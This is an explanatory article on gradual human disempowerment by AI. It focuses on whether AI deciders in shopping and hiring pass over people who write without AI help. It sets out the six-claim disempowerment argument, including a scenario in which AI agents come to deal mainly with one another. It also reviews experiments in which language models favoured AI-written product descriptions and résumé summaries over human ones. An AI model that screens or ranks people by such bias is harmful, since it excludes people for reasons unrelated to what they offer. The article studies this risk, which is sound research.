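# Exclusion of unassisted people as a pathway to gradual human disempowerment

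## Gradual disempowerment and people who deal without AI help

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, and possibly irreversible, loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI systems replace people in the work and decisions that sustain them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast it with the abrupt AI takeover that writers on AI safety discuss more often. In their account, people can lose influence without any conflict, as they and their firms hand over one task after another because an AI system does it better or more cheaply. Eventually, institutions that used to depend on people no longer do.

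Part of gradual disempowerment concerns ordinary dealings, such as who buys from whom, who hires whom, and whose offer gets a reply. Suppose a woman is selling a second-hand desk on an online marketplace and writes a short, plain listing herself. Three other sellers offer the same desk in the same condition at the same price, but they had a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write their listings. A buyer asks the AI assistant on his phone which desk to get and takes its first recommendation without reading any of the listings.

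Her listing might come last because her desk is worse or costs more, which is ordinary competition. But it might also come last because a person's prose reads differently from a language model's, which has nothing to do with the desk. This example is invented, but it is close to a real experiment. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that when language models chose between products based on human-written or machine-written descriptions, they picked the machine-written one more often than human judges did.

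One lost sale matters little, but the same bias across millions of sales, job applications and negotiations could deprive people of economic standing (their recognized ability to take part in markets at all) and bargaining leverage (their power to obtain better terms). This may be a separate route to disempowerment or another case of machines outcompeting people. The woman could avoid the bias by having an AI system write her listing or handle the whole sale, but it is disputed whether she would then keep her influence or give up the part in economic life that she stood to lose.

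### The parties to a dealing

In law and economics, a principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. For most of history the agent was another person, such as a broker or an attorney. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little step-by-step human direction. Delegation means handing a dealing to an agent. The man buying the desk does not delegate, because his assistant only recommends a desk and he pays for it himself. If he gave the assistant his bank details and told it to buy him a desk for under a hundred dollars, it would be his agent.

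Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) describes AI personal assistants, such as Meta's Muse, that can already find deals and complete purchases. Andrew Lipsman, an independent commerce analyst, told the programme that most shoppers still use AI to find products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. Some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents from their sites.

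The decider is the human or AI system that chooses among offers, applicants or partners. It can be hard to tell who that is. A buyer who always takes the top recommendation is only nominally the decider, because the sorting that lost the woman her sale happened before he looked at any offers. A choice can therefore pass to an AI system without anyone having delegated it.

An assisted person uses an AI system to write, advise or act in a dealing, and an unassisted person does not. Both terms apply to a particular dealing. A teacher who plans her lessons with a chatbot all week is unassisted when she writes her own advertisement for a desk on Saturday. The buyer and the three rival sellers in the example are all assisted.

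Surveys of chatbot use give a rough idea of how many people might deal with AI help and how many without it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed US adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that about half use AI chatbots and about half never do. Most people aged 65 and over never use one, and L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) reports a similar age gap among shoppers, with baby boomers far behind younger generations. Most nonusers in the Pew survey avoid chatbots by choice. They named lack of interest as a major reason much more often than not knowing how, and most thought it unlikely that they would start within a year. Someone who declines help is in a different position from someone who cannot get it, but an AI decider that reads only the listing cannot tell them apart.

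The evidence about buyers is weaker. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports a count by the software company Adobe, in which visits to US retail sites through links in AI services rose 91% on Cyber Monday 2026 over the year before. Adobe does not give these visits as a share of the total, and it sells a product for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. A click on a link also does not reveal whether the shopper or the assistant did the choosing. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports both Adobe's finding that these visitors buy more readily than others and the opposite finding from Quantum Metric, an analytics firm. It adds that automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than people do. For now, the woman with the desk is therefore much more likely to meet a buyer who has an assistant than an AI agent buying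 for someone. Job applicants are in a similar position, since employers use language models to screen résumés and many applicants use them to polish theirs.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors circulated a long version of their argument in January 2025 and published a shorter one at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It rests on six claims, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from an organization that gives career advice, restates in plain terms:

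1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests today. Wars and pollution are plain exceptions, but on the whole people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these systems.
2. Two things keep the systems in line with what people want: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thinking.
3. As the systems come to rely less on human labor and thinking and more on AI, both of these holds weaken, and results drift away from what people want.
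4. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems can pursue such rewards more single-mindedly than human staff would, which widens the drift and also helps them to win the roles.
5. Drift in one system feeds drift in another. Powerful companies, for instance, have long influenced governments.
6. If the drift continues across several systems at once, people lose the ability to affect outcomes, perhaps for good. In the extreme case they could die out.

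People can fall behind AI systems and still have the means to live, and only the last claim in the argument is about losing those means.

Most of the argument depends on the distinction in claim 2 between explicit and implicit influence. People exert explicit influence on purpose, as when they vote a government out or stop buying from a firm. They exert implicit influence without trying to, because employers and governments need them. A factory owner who needs two hundred workers has to offer wages and hours that two hundred people will accept. A government that needs clerks, police officers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to serve and pay. The workers don't set out to steer the economy toward feeding families, but it does so partly because owners cannot run their factories without them. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because it works even for people who never think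 about it.

Explicit influence depends partly on implicit influence. Consumers can influence the market only with the money they have, which most people earn by working. Voting depends less directly on work, so the argument is more open to doubt there. An electorate that no longer worked could still vote, and could vote itself an income. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless hold that AI can weaken voting as well as consumer choice. A government that could draw its revenue from AI-run firms and staff its offices with AI systems would lose much of its practical reason to heed voters, whatever the constitution required. Nobody knows how long voters' legal rights would last once the government no longer needed them. States that live off oil are the closest existing example, but even they need people to staff their ministries and armies.

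80,000 Hours describes how people could gradually lose control to AI systems they adopted because the systems worked well. A financial firm installs an AI trading system and beats its rivals, or a politician wins an election with AI advisers, and competitors copy them to avoid falling behind. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find that they do not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. By then, signs that the systems are pursuing measures of success that no longer match people's good may come too late to act on. No AI system in this sequence deceives anyone or disobeys an instruction, so the usual work on keeping AI systems honest and obedient would not prevent it.

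80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that AI systems that are not scheming against anyone may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence step by step. This is a fair criticism of claim 3 in particular, which is conditional, and the six claims together do not establish that institutions will stop relying on people. If AI progress paused or plateaued for a long time, many people would still have jobs in which they are needed.

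### Where exclusion might enter

In the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose their roles mainly through competition, as machines become better or cheaper alternatives. A publisher who replaces a translator with software because it costs less and does the job may have compared the two carefully and judged her fairly.

But the January 2025 version also notes that AI systems may take over decisions about hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. *Why do we need social singularity?* likewise includes both the replacement of labor and the loss of human roles in economic decision-making when it summarizes the economic part of the argument. These would affect the translator in different ways. Software may do her job, or it may screen her application for a job that a person will still do and rank it low.

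The exclusion hypothesis builds on this second point. It holds that once AI systems choose suppliers, staff and partners, they may refuse or overlook people without AI help, even when what those people offer is just as good. Handing these decisions to AI systems does not necessarily lead to such exclusion. An AI system could choose suppliers more fairly than a purchasing manager who favors his friends, and a seller who has a good desk but advertises poorly might do better under it. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, sees AI assistants as a chance to connect smaller merchants with buyers, according to etailment. Shopify has an interest in saying so, but it could be right. The hypothesis therefore also requires that AI systems favor AI-presented offers for reasons unrelated to what is on offer, and only experiments can show whether they do.

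If the premise holds, Laurito and colleagues, who include Kulveit, foresee harm in two scenarios. In the one they call conservative, AI remains mostly a tool. Companies and institutions use assistants to sort large volumes of pitches, and the assistants favor pitches written with the best language models. Everybody else faces what they call a "gate tax", the price of access to such a model. People who cannot or will not pay it lose business, and those who pay are also worse off because they are buying protection from a defect in somebody else's software. In the scenario they call speculative, AI agents trade on their own account and ordinary people have no access to the best models. The agents might gradually come to deal mainly with one another, and the bias would marginalize people as a class, including those willing to pay for help.

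People without AI help will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit and colleagues, expect this order. They also warn that a team may outcompete people who work alone while its output departs from what its human members value. Important work would then drift away from human values even though a person still puts their name to it.

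Sharma and colleagues also describe people being "progressively excluded from central systems" and having fewer ways to influence those systems. They use "excluded" for everyone whom AI has pushed out, including both the translator who lost work to cheaper software and the seller whose listing went unread. The exclusion hypothesis needs a narrower sense of the word, because it concerns only people who lost out for some reason other than the quality or price of what they offered.

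## What counts as exclusion, and how it differs from losing a fair contest

Competitive displacement means losing business or work because a rival's offer is better or cheaper. If the woman with the desk asks a hundred dollars and another seller asks eighty for the same desk, he displaces her, even if a language model told him what price to set. Exclusion happens when a decider refuses or overlooks someone, or when that person cannot take part at all, for reasons other than the quality and price of what they offer.

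One possible cause of exclusion is AI-favoring bias, a decider's preference for AI-presented offers that does not reflect any difference relevant to the choice. Bias does not always exclude people. A biased assistant might still recommend an unassisted seller's desk if she cut the price to seventy dollars, in which case the bias would cost her money without excluding her. Exclusion can also happen without bias. A marketplace that accepts listings only from software turns her away without comparing her desk to anyone else's.

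This definition of bias follows Laurito and colleagues, who call a choice pattern discriminatory if it has a real impact and "tracks the identity of candidates without thereby tracking other choice-relevant features". Suppose a buyer of desks always picks sellers who belong to a furniture restorers' guild. Under their definition, this is discriminatory if guild members pack desks no better than other sellers, but not if they pack more carefully, because choosing by membership then gets him more careful packing.

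In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a survey of economic theories, Onuchic (2022) uses a broader definition that covers any difference in treatment between ostensibly equal people based only on their observable identity. A careful packer outside the guild could complain under this definition but not under the narrow one. Onuchic concedes that the broad definition is incomplete until someone specifies how the people must be equal.

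### Four reasons for passing someone over

An AI making a decision might pass over an unassisted person because it simply prefers others, because it draws a faulty inference from her style, because it draws an accurate inference from group averages, or because she really is harder to deal with.

An assistant with a brute preference chooses a desk for reasons unrelated to the desk itself, even though the buyer wanted the best one. Economists call the human version taste-based discrimination. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, as Onuchic describes it, employers dislike hiring Black workers even though those workers are just as productive as white ones. A language model could behave similarly without disliking anyone, if its training had made it more likely to pick a certain kind of text whatever the user asked for.

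*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tests whether AI models favor their own writing. It uses data from Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models both wrote the texts and chose between them. Some models write more appealing text than others, and some choose AI text more often, whichever model wrote it. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that models picked their own text about two percentage points more often than other models' text, a difference that could easily be chance. A gap of five points would very probably have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and none of the five models is newer than 2024. Still, these models seem to prefer model-written prose in general. An unassisted seller would then be at a disadvantage whichever assistant the buyer used, while a seller who used a different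 company's model from the buyer's would not.

In a faulty inference, the assistant treats smooth AI prose as a sign that the desk itself is better. Laurito and colleagues think a halo effect of this kind is the most plausible explanation in some cases. Familiarity may also contribute. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it.

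A single choice does not show whether a brute preference or a faulty inference produced it. One could test this by giving the assistant an inspector's certificate that the two desks are identical. If the assistant had been guessing at quality from style, it should start choosing evenly, but if it had a brute preference, it would keep picking the AI-written listing. Laurito and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes and count both as bias.

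In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the experiments, Yu (2025) doubts that the results show bias against a group. None of the texts had a label naming its author, so the models may simply have reacted to style. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the results could be described this way, but answers that the assistant would still be treating prose style as evidence about the goods, and that people would be harmed just the same. That seems right about the harm, but Yu's point affects who suffers it. If the models respond to style, an unassisted person who happens to write like a chatbot would not be disadvantaged. Laurito and colleagues also allow that the models may be reacting partly to traces of race, class or nationality in human prose that AI prose lacks, in which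 case some unassisted people would lose far more than others.

Accurate inference from group averages is harder to classify. Economists call it statistical discrimination, and Onuchic traces the standard model to Edmund Phelps (1972). An employer cannot see a worker's productivity directly. The employer sees an imperfect signal of it, such as a test score, and also sees which group the worker belongs to. If productivity and the errors in the signal both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

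estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w equals V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true productivity within the group and N is the variance of the errors. When the signal is noisier, N is larger and the group average gets more weight.

Suppose a buying assistant estimates how often sellers deliver on time. It compares an assisted seller with an unassisted one, and both have short records that suggest 90 percent. Assisted sellers average 90 percent and unassisted sellers 80 percent, and w is one half for both groups. The assistant then estimates 90 percent for the assisted seller and 85 percent for the unassisted one, and buys from the assisted seller. These numbers are invented, and unassisted sellers could just as well have the higher average. For example, chatbots make fraudulent listings easy to produce, so a clumsy human listing might be a sign of an honest seller.

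Under the narrow definition this is not bias, because the assistant tracks something the buyer cares about. But if the unassisted seller actually delivers on time 90 percent of the time, she lost because of what other people did, and this counts as exclusion even without AI-favoring bias. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon, in *Discrimination by People and by Algorithms*, call such generalizations statistically accurate but normatively undesirable. They argue that AI systems may reduce discrimination that comes from personal taste or prejudice but cannot avoid the statistical kind, because they work by generalizing from large databases.

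Onuchic argues that statistical discrimination is often inefficient, which weakens the defense that the assistant is just making efficient use of the information it has. Employers can fall into "learning traps", in which they never find out how good the workers they disfavor are. Likewise, an assistant that never buys from unassisted sellers will never see the deliveries that would correct its estimate of them. Whether an early gap between workers closes depends on what employers observe. In a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici that Onuchic describes, similarly qualified workers are eventually treated alike on average when employers learn from good news about them, but workers who started out almost equal can have very different careers when employers learn from bad news.

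The last reason is that some unassisted people really are harder to deal with. They reply slowly, write descriptions that a program cannot sort into fields such as price and width, and make claims that it cannot check, such as that the desk came from a smoke-free home. A buyer who passes them over for this is normally taking the better deal. Yu suggests that some of the models' preference for AI prose may also reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

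The fairness of a requirement depends partly on whether it serves a purpose. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) discusses Griggs v. Duke Power, a US Supreme Court case about an electricity company that required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. The rule treated Black and white employees with the same schooling alike. But it held back Black employees who could do the work but had no diploma, in part because of discrimination in schools. The Court found the rule discriminatory because the diploma had no bearing on the ability to do the jobs. A buyer who insists on machine-readable dimensions because a desk has to fit an alcove is like an employer who requires a license to drive a truck. If the buyer's software discards any listing without a product code, and nobody needs the code, the case is closer to Griggs.

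### Exclusion without a preference

A protocol is a fixed set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Suppose a hotel chain buys second-hand desks through a protocol that requires every offer to arrive as structured data and every counteroffer to get an answer within two seconds. A woman with desks to sell emails her offer, which never reaches the program that compares offers. That program may treat the offers it receives fairly, or even favor those written in plain human prose, but she loses because her offer is never compared.

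The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, whom Onuchic quotes, use "institutional discrimination" to mean differential treatment that organizational rules can cause, even without personal prejudice or guesses based on group averages. Laurito and colleagues likewise accept that AI agents could come to deal mostly with one another without any bias in how they choose.

In his work on social exclusion, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished active exclusion, which someone brings about deliberately, from passive exclusion, which results from processes that nobody aimed at the people left out. The hotel chain's exclusion of people who sell by email is active if its managers chose the two-second limit to get rid of small sellers, and passive if its engineers only wanted speed and never thought about those people. GSDRC's *social exclusion concept application and scrutiny*, a summary of Sen's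 paper, notes that the distinction matters for policy as well as for explaining causes. A law against deliberate exclusion would cover the managers' decision but not the engineers' mistake, which a simple web form might fix.

Sen also distinguished exclusions that are bad in themselves from those that are bad because they lead to poverty. Losing one sale costs the woman a hundred dollars, but being unable to trade where her neighbors trade might matter to her even if she had plenty of money.

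A person can also be let in on bad terms. The hotel chain might accept emailed offers but deduct fifteen dollars from each for having a clerk type them in. Paying the "gate tax" for access to a good language model would be another example. Nevile (2007), in *Amartya K. Sen and social exclusion*, reports an objection by Andries du Toit, who thinks the idea of exclusion has limited use in development studies because chronic poverty often comes from "adverse incorporation", or inclusion on very poor terms. Nevile replies that research on exclusion had already moved past a simple division between the included and the excluded. Silver (2007), in *The process of social exclusion*, argues that exclusion, unlike poverty, has no official thresholds, so people are always somewhere on a continuum with several dimensions. An unassisted seller whose listing always appears on the fifth page of results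 is still in the market in some sense, but there is no agreed cutoff for when she has left it.

### Changing only who presents the offer

Researchers can test whether a decision-maker treats unassisted people differently by keeping the offer the same and changing only who presents it. Economists have long tested employers this way. In a Swedish study that Laurito and colleagues took as their model, Carlsson and Rooth sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so any difference in response must have come from the name.

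Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used the same method on language models in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models to estimate salaries and changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one. The estimates rose by about 10 percent. This result concerns AI as a subject, not as a seller, but it shows how much a single detail can change a model's estimate.

Experiments on offers can vary either the label or the wording. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) kept the text the same and swapped its label to see how people judge text marked as AI-generated, which tests their reaction to a stated identity. Laurito and colleagues tested the reaction to style by changing the description of a product but not the product itself. Listings in online marketplaces seldom say who wrote them, so style probably matters more there.

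Swapping the words raises the problem that one text may simply be better. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked human judges, who did not know who had written what, to make the same choices, and counted as bias only the excess:

bias = share of AI-presented offers chosen by models − share chosen by people

If models picked the AI-written listing 80 times in 100 and people picked it 60 times, the bias would be 20 points. Subtracting the human rate is meant to remove the effect of any real signs of quality in the prose, which should sway people too. But an early version of the paper from 2024 concedes that language models may be "superhuman" shoppers, able to notice real signs of quality that people miss, in which case the measure would overstate the bias. It would understate the bias if AI prose appealed to people and models alike for no good reason, since the subtraction would cancel the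 shared part. Without a check on the goods themselves, such as which desk lasts longer, the human baseline is only a reasonable stand-in for their quality.

The test also depends on what one holds fixed. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers studying discrimination must state explicitly what makes two people equally qualified. In one of their experiments, hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. With work experience held fixed, résumés with distinctively white and distinctively Black names got about the same ratings. Another set had Black names and the thinner experience that Black applicants could expect after discrimination in earlier applications. Managers rated these about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the white set, even though the researchers had told them where the gap in experience came from.

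Seller reviews could hide earlier bias in the same way. If assistants passed over the woman for two years because of her prose, she might have six reviews while an equally reliable assisted seller has two hundred. A new assistant that ignores prose and ranks sellers by number of reviews would pass the counterfactual test if the test held reviews fixed. She would still lose because of the earlier bias.

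### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI-written listing for a desk gives its width, and a listing that another seller wrote herself does not. A buyer with a narrow alcove has good reason to choose the desk he knows will fit. That is competition, and she can respond by measuring her desk and adding the width. Laurito and colleagues tried to rule out such cases by having the models write from a list of features extracted from the human description. Yu objects that amateur writing may still seem less polished when the facts are the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that professionals often write the product descriptions on e-commerce sites, and that "effective" has no clear meaning unless one says for whom. If human readers also find the AI listing clearer, the seller who used it has presented his desk better. If only other models find it clearer, his advantage is in communicating with machines,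 which Kulveit and colleagues regard as the risk they set out to study, not as an excuse for it.

When writing is part of what a person sells, losing because of its style is more likely to count as losing a fair contest. Laurito and colleagues noted in the 2024 version of their paper that the style of an abstract may be a fair sample of the style of the whole paper. Similarly, an employer can reasonably judge a copywriter by her cover letter, though it would be odd to judge a plumber that way.

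Suppose a buyer passes over a woman selling a desk who takes two days to answer, and deals instead with an AI agent that answers at once. If he would also pass over an AI agent that took two days, he is responding to the delay. If he needs the desk by Friday, the delay makes her offer worse, and a faster seller has displaced her. But if he plans to collect it next month and his software closes every negotiation after an hour by default, the deadline serves no purpose of his. The software has then excluded her by a neutral rule, much as Duke Power's diploma requirement excluded people who could do the work. Some deadlines fall in between because they benefit the buyer only slightly. A deadline might save him a few cents in computing, for example, and people will disagree about whether that is reason enough for it.

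A person who edits an AI draft is assisted by definition, but the counterfactual test doesn't clearly apply to her because she and the model both wrote the listing. The result depends on what the decider reacts to. An AI buyer that responds to style would favor her if she changed three words but might not if she rewrote every sentence, although she used a chatbot both times. A human buyer who learns about the draft may judge her listing more harshly, since *Human Bias in the Face of AI* reports that people are biased against text labeled as AI-generated. Whether she has lost anything also depends on why she used the chatbot. She has lost nothing if she likes writing with one, but she is subject to the gate tax if she would have preferred to write the listing herself and used the chatbot only to get past other people's software.

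The counterfactual test gives its starkest result in a market open only to agents, because an offer that an agent could submit isn't considered at all if it comes from a person. Yet the market may have no bias in favor of AI, and its operators may have a good reason for the rule if the market has to match thousands of offers a second. The rule's effect on the woman depends on whether she can get an agent. If the market accepts any cheap agent, her desk can still take part through one, and only she is excluded. If it admits only agents that a few companies keep for their own use, as in the more speculative future that Laurito and colleagues describe, neither she nor her desk can get in at any price.

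## Experiments on whom AI and human deciders favor

A market that admits only AI agents excludes unassisted sellers by rule. In an open market, an unassisted seller loses a sale only if the decider prefers another offer. Researchers have tested these preferences with and without labels saying who wrote the text. In the main experiments, AI deciders usually chose AI-written text when it was unlabeled, but they rated a text lower when a label said an AI had written it. People gave worse terms to partners they thought were AI.

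### Two descriptions of the same item

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots from Wikipedia. Five language models then wrote another version of each text. For a product, a model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For a paper, it received everything except the abstract, and the prompt limited the length because AI abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as human ones. For a film, it received only the title and the year.

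The same five models then acted as deciders. The prompts resembled requests people might make of an assistant, such as asking it to recommend one of two marketplace products or one of two papers for a literature review. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written text.

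| Item and author of the AI text | AI deciders | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as the gap between how often models and people chose the AI-written text. The models chose GPT-4's film summaries 70 percent of the time, 20 points above an even split. But people chose them 58 percent of the time, so the summaries probably had some appeal for any reader, and the gap is only 12 points. For GPT-3.5's summaries, subtracting the human figure leaves no bias. The models also favored GPT-4's product descriptions, which people chose only 36 percent of the time, so the gap for products is wider than a comparison with an even split would suggest.

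The human figures come from just 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, whom Laurito and colleagues found through an online job board. The assistants were not making real purchases. The only AI texts they read were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there are no human figures for the other three models' writing. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

With only six judges, one unusual person can shift the average considerably. Suppose five of them chose the film with GPT-4's summary 66 percent of the time and the sixth chose it 18 percent of the time. The average would be 58 percent, as in the table, but without the sixth judge the gap between the models and the humans on films would shrink from 12 points to 4. The product result is much less sensitive to a single judge. Even if one judge had never chosen a product with GPT-4's description, the other five would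 have averaged only 43 percent, less than half the models' 89 percent.

The film test has another weakness. The models wrote those summaries from memory, so the two versions may have covered different parts of the plot, and a decider may have preferred one for its content. The two texts shared much more content in the product and paper tests.

The human texts were also better than what most people write. Professionals probably wrote many of the product descriptions, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. The woman's short, plain listing might do worse against a chatbot's than a copywriter's would, but the experiment did not separate practiced writers from amateurs.

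### The order of the options

Language models often pick an option because of its place in the list. When GPT-4 had written the AI texts, Llama 3.1 chose the first of two products 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either author, but it also makes any real preference look smaller.

Laurito and colleagues give an example in which a model takes the first text in 80 of 100 choices, whatever the texts say, and picks the AI text in 18 of the other 20. The AI text comes first in half of the 80, which gives it another 40 choices and a total of 58 out of 100. That looks like a slight preference, but the model strongly favors AI text when its choice depends on what the texts say.

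Żatuchin checked the experiment's public files to see how much the order of the options mattered. In the runs that recorded order, position alone determined the choice on a median of 40 percent of items. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time overall, but 83 percent on the items where it gave the same answer in both orders. The effect of position also varied between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another on the same day, and it made no clear choice in more than a fifth of its film trials. Żatuchin also found that every run of the paper test used 93 papers instead of 100.

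These problems make any single model's figure unreliable, especially for films, but they do not account for the main result. Choosing by the order of the options pulls the figures toward 50 percent, yet on products all five models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

A more serious limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier. There seems to be no published rerun of the three tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 89 percent figure comes from models that shoppers' assistants probably no longer use.

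### Screening résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for the same kind of bias in hiring. They used 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before language models were widely used. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and named the stronger candidate.

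Xu and colleagues report how much more often each model chose its own summary than the applicant's. After adjustments for quality, GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 82 percentage points, meaning it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The other four large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, had gaps of at least 67 points. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had a gap of 28 points, and the smallest model had no clear preference.

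The adjustments matter because a language model may write better summaries than a bank teller does. Xu and colleagues first used a regression to control for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. Then they recruited 18 people online to compare 30 pairs of summaries each. Half compared human summaries with AI ones, and the rest compared summaries by two different models. The models kept choosing their own summaries over the applicants', even when people thought the applicant's was better.

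Neither check fully addresses the possibility that the AI summaries contained more information. In one example from the paper, the applicant asks for a job in customer service and describes a friendly and outgoing attitude. GPT-4-turbo's version includes a university degree, a second language and top customer satisfaction ratings. A recruiter who saw only these two texts would have a good reason to choose GPT-4-turbo's. In an actual screening, the degree would appear further down the page whichever summary she used, so her modest summary would hurt her chances less.

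Another version of the test partly addresses this objection. Xu and colleagues asked the models to polish the applicant's own summary without changing the experience or qualifications in it. Most models still preferred the polished text to the original. The preference was generally weaker, but the gap still exceeded 90 points for some models. Extra facts therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although clearer wording might explain some of the rest.

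To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each run, they took five people and gave a model two versions of each person's résumé, one with a summary the person wrote and one with a summary the model wrote. The model had to pick four of the ten. A neutral model would pick two of each kind on average, because both sets describe the same five careers. Résumés with AI summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture.

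If "60 percent more likely" is a ratio, the AI versions got about two and a half of the four places. Elsewhere Xu and colleagues use the same phrase for a gap in percentage points, and if it means that here, the AI versions got about three and a half. Half of the résumés in the pool had a summary written by the same model the employer used, which would be unusual in practice. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where Xu is a doctoral candidate, still described the study as a working paper in June.

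The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Xu and colleagues told the models not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. This lowered Llama 3.3's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. They also had each large model vote alongside two small models and took the majority decision, which reduced all three gaps to between 23 and 30 points.

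Some of the improvement from voting may be noise. The two small models had little or no preference between human and AI text, but this could be either because they weighed both texts fairly or because they picked almost at random. If an employer replaced them with two coin tosses, the coins would disagree half of the time and leave the decision to the large model. The rest of the time they would agree and decide the result, favoring each side equally often. This alone would cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41. An employer who used such a panel might therefore treat unassisted applicants more evenly but get worse at finding good ones.

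### The decider's own model or any model

Xu and colleagues call their finding self-preference, but each model compared human text only with its own. These comparisons cannot show whether a model favors its own writing or AI writing in general. An applicant can use any chatbot if employers' models favor AI writing in general, but if each model favors its own, she has to guess which one the employer uses, and a wrong guess might leave her hardly better off than if she had written the summary herself.

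In comparisons between two models' summaries, after the adjustments for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama 3.3's by 15.5. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 had little preference either way. When Xu and colleagues used people's judgments to measure quality, none of the models' preferences for their own summaries was statistically significant. Even DeepSeek-V3's 15.5-point preference is far smaller than the gaps of 67 points or more between large models' summaries and human ones.

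This fits Żatuchin's analysis of the earlier experiments, in which the five models shared a preference for AI prose but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. The other research Żatuchin reviews is mixed. Yang and co-authors tested 20 AI judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favored their own text and nine favored the other text. Tan and co-authors found a larger effect, which Żatuchin puts at about 15 points, when models answered questions using two passages, one of them written by a model. In that setting, however, a model's own passage also repeats what the model already believes, so agreement with the content could explain the result.

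An applicant therefore probably gains much more from using a model at all than from using the same one as the employer. This inference is indirect, though, because Xu and colleagues never had a model compare a human-written summary with one written by a different model.

### Labels that name the author

In all of these tests, deciders could only infer the author's identity from the prose. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested what happens when passages are attributed to an author. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus ride in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

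Haverals and Martin showed some deciders the passages without labels, some with correct labels, and some with swapped labels that attributed GPT-4's text to a human and Queneau's to an AI. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The row without labels comes closest to testing newer deciders for AI-favoring bias, since Haverals and Martin ran their experiments between April and June 2025. The AI models showed no preference for AI text. People chose it slightly more often than the models did, so the bias would be about minus 6 points on the measure that Laurito and colleagues use.

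The effect did not appear in this experiment, but the experiment differed too much from the product test to count as a failed replication. Its human text was a published translation of a celebrated stylist, whereas the human texts in the product test were advertisements. Its deciders also judged how well a passage fitted a style, a narrower task than choosing what to recommend. Newer models may have lost the bias, or the bias may not extend to literature. Rerunning the product test on current models would show which.

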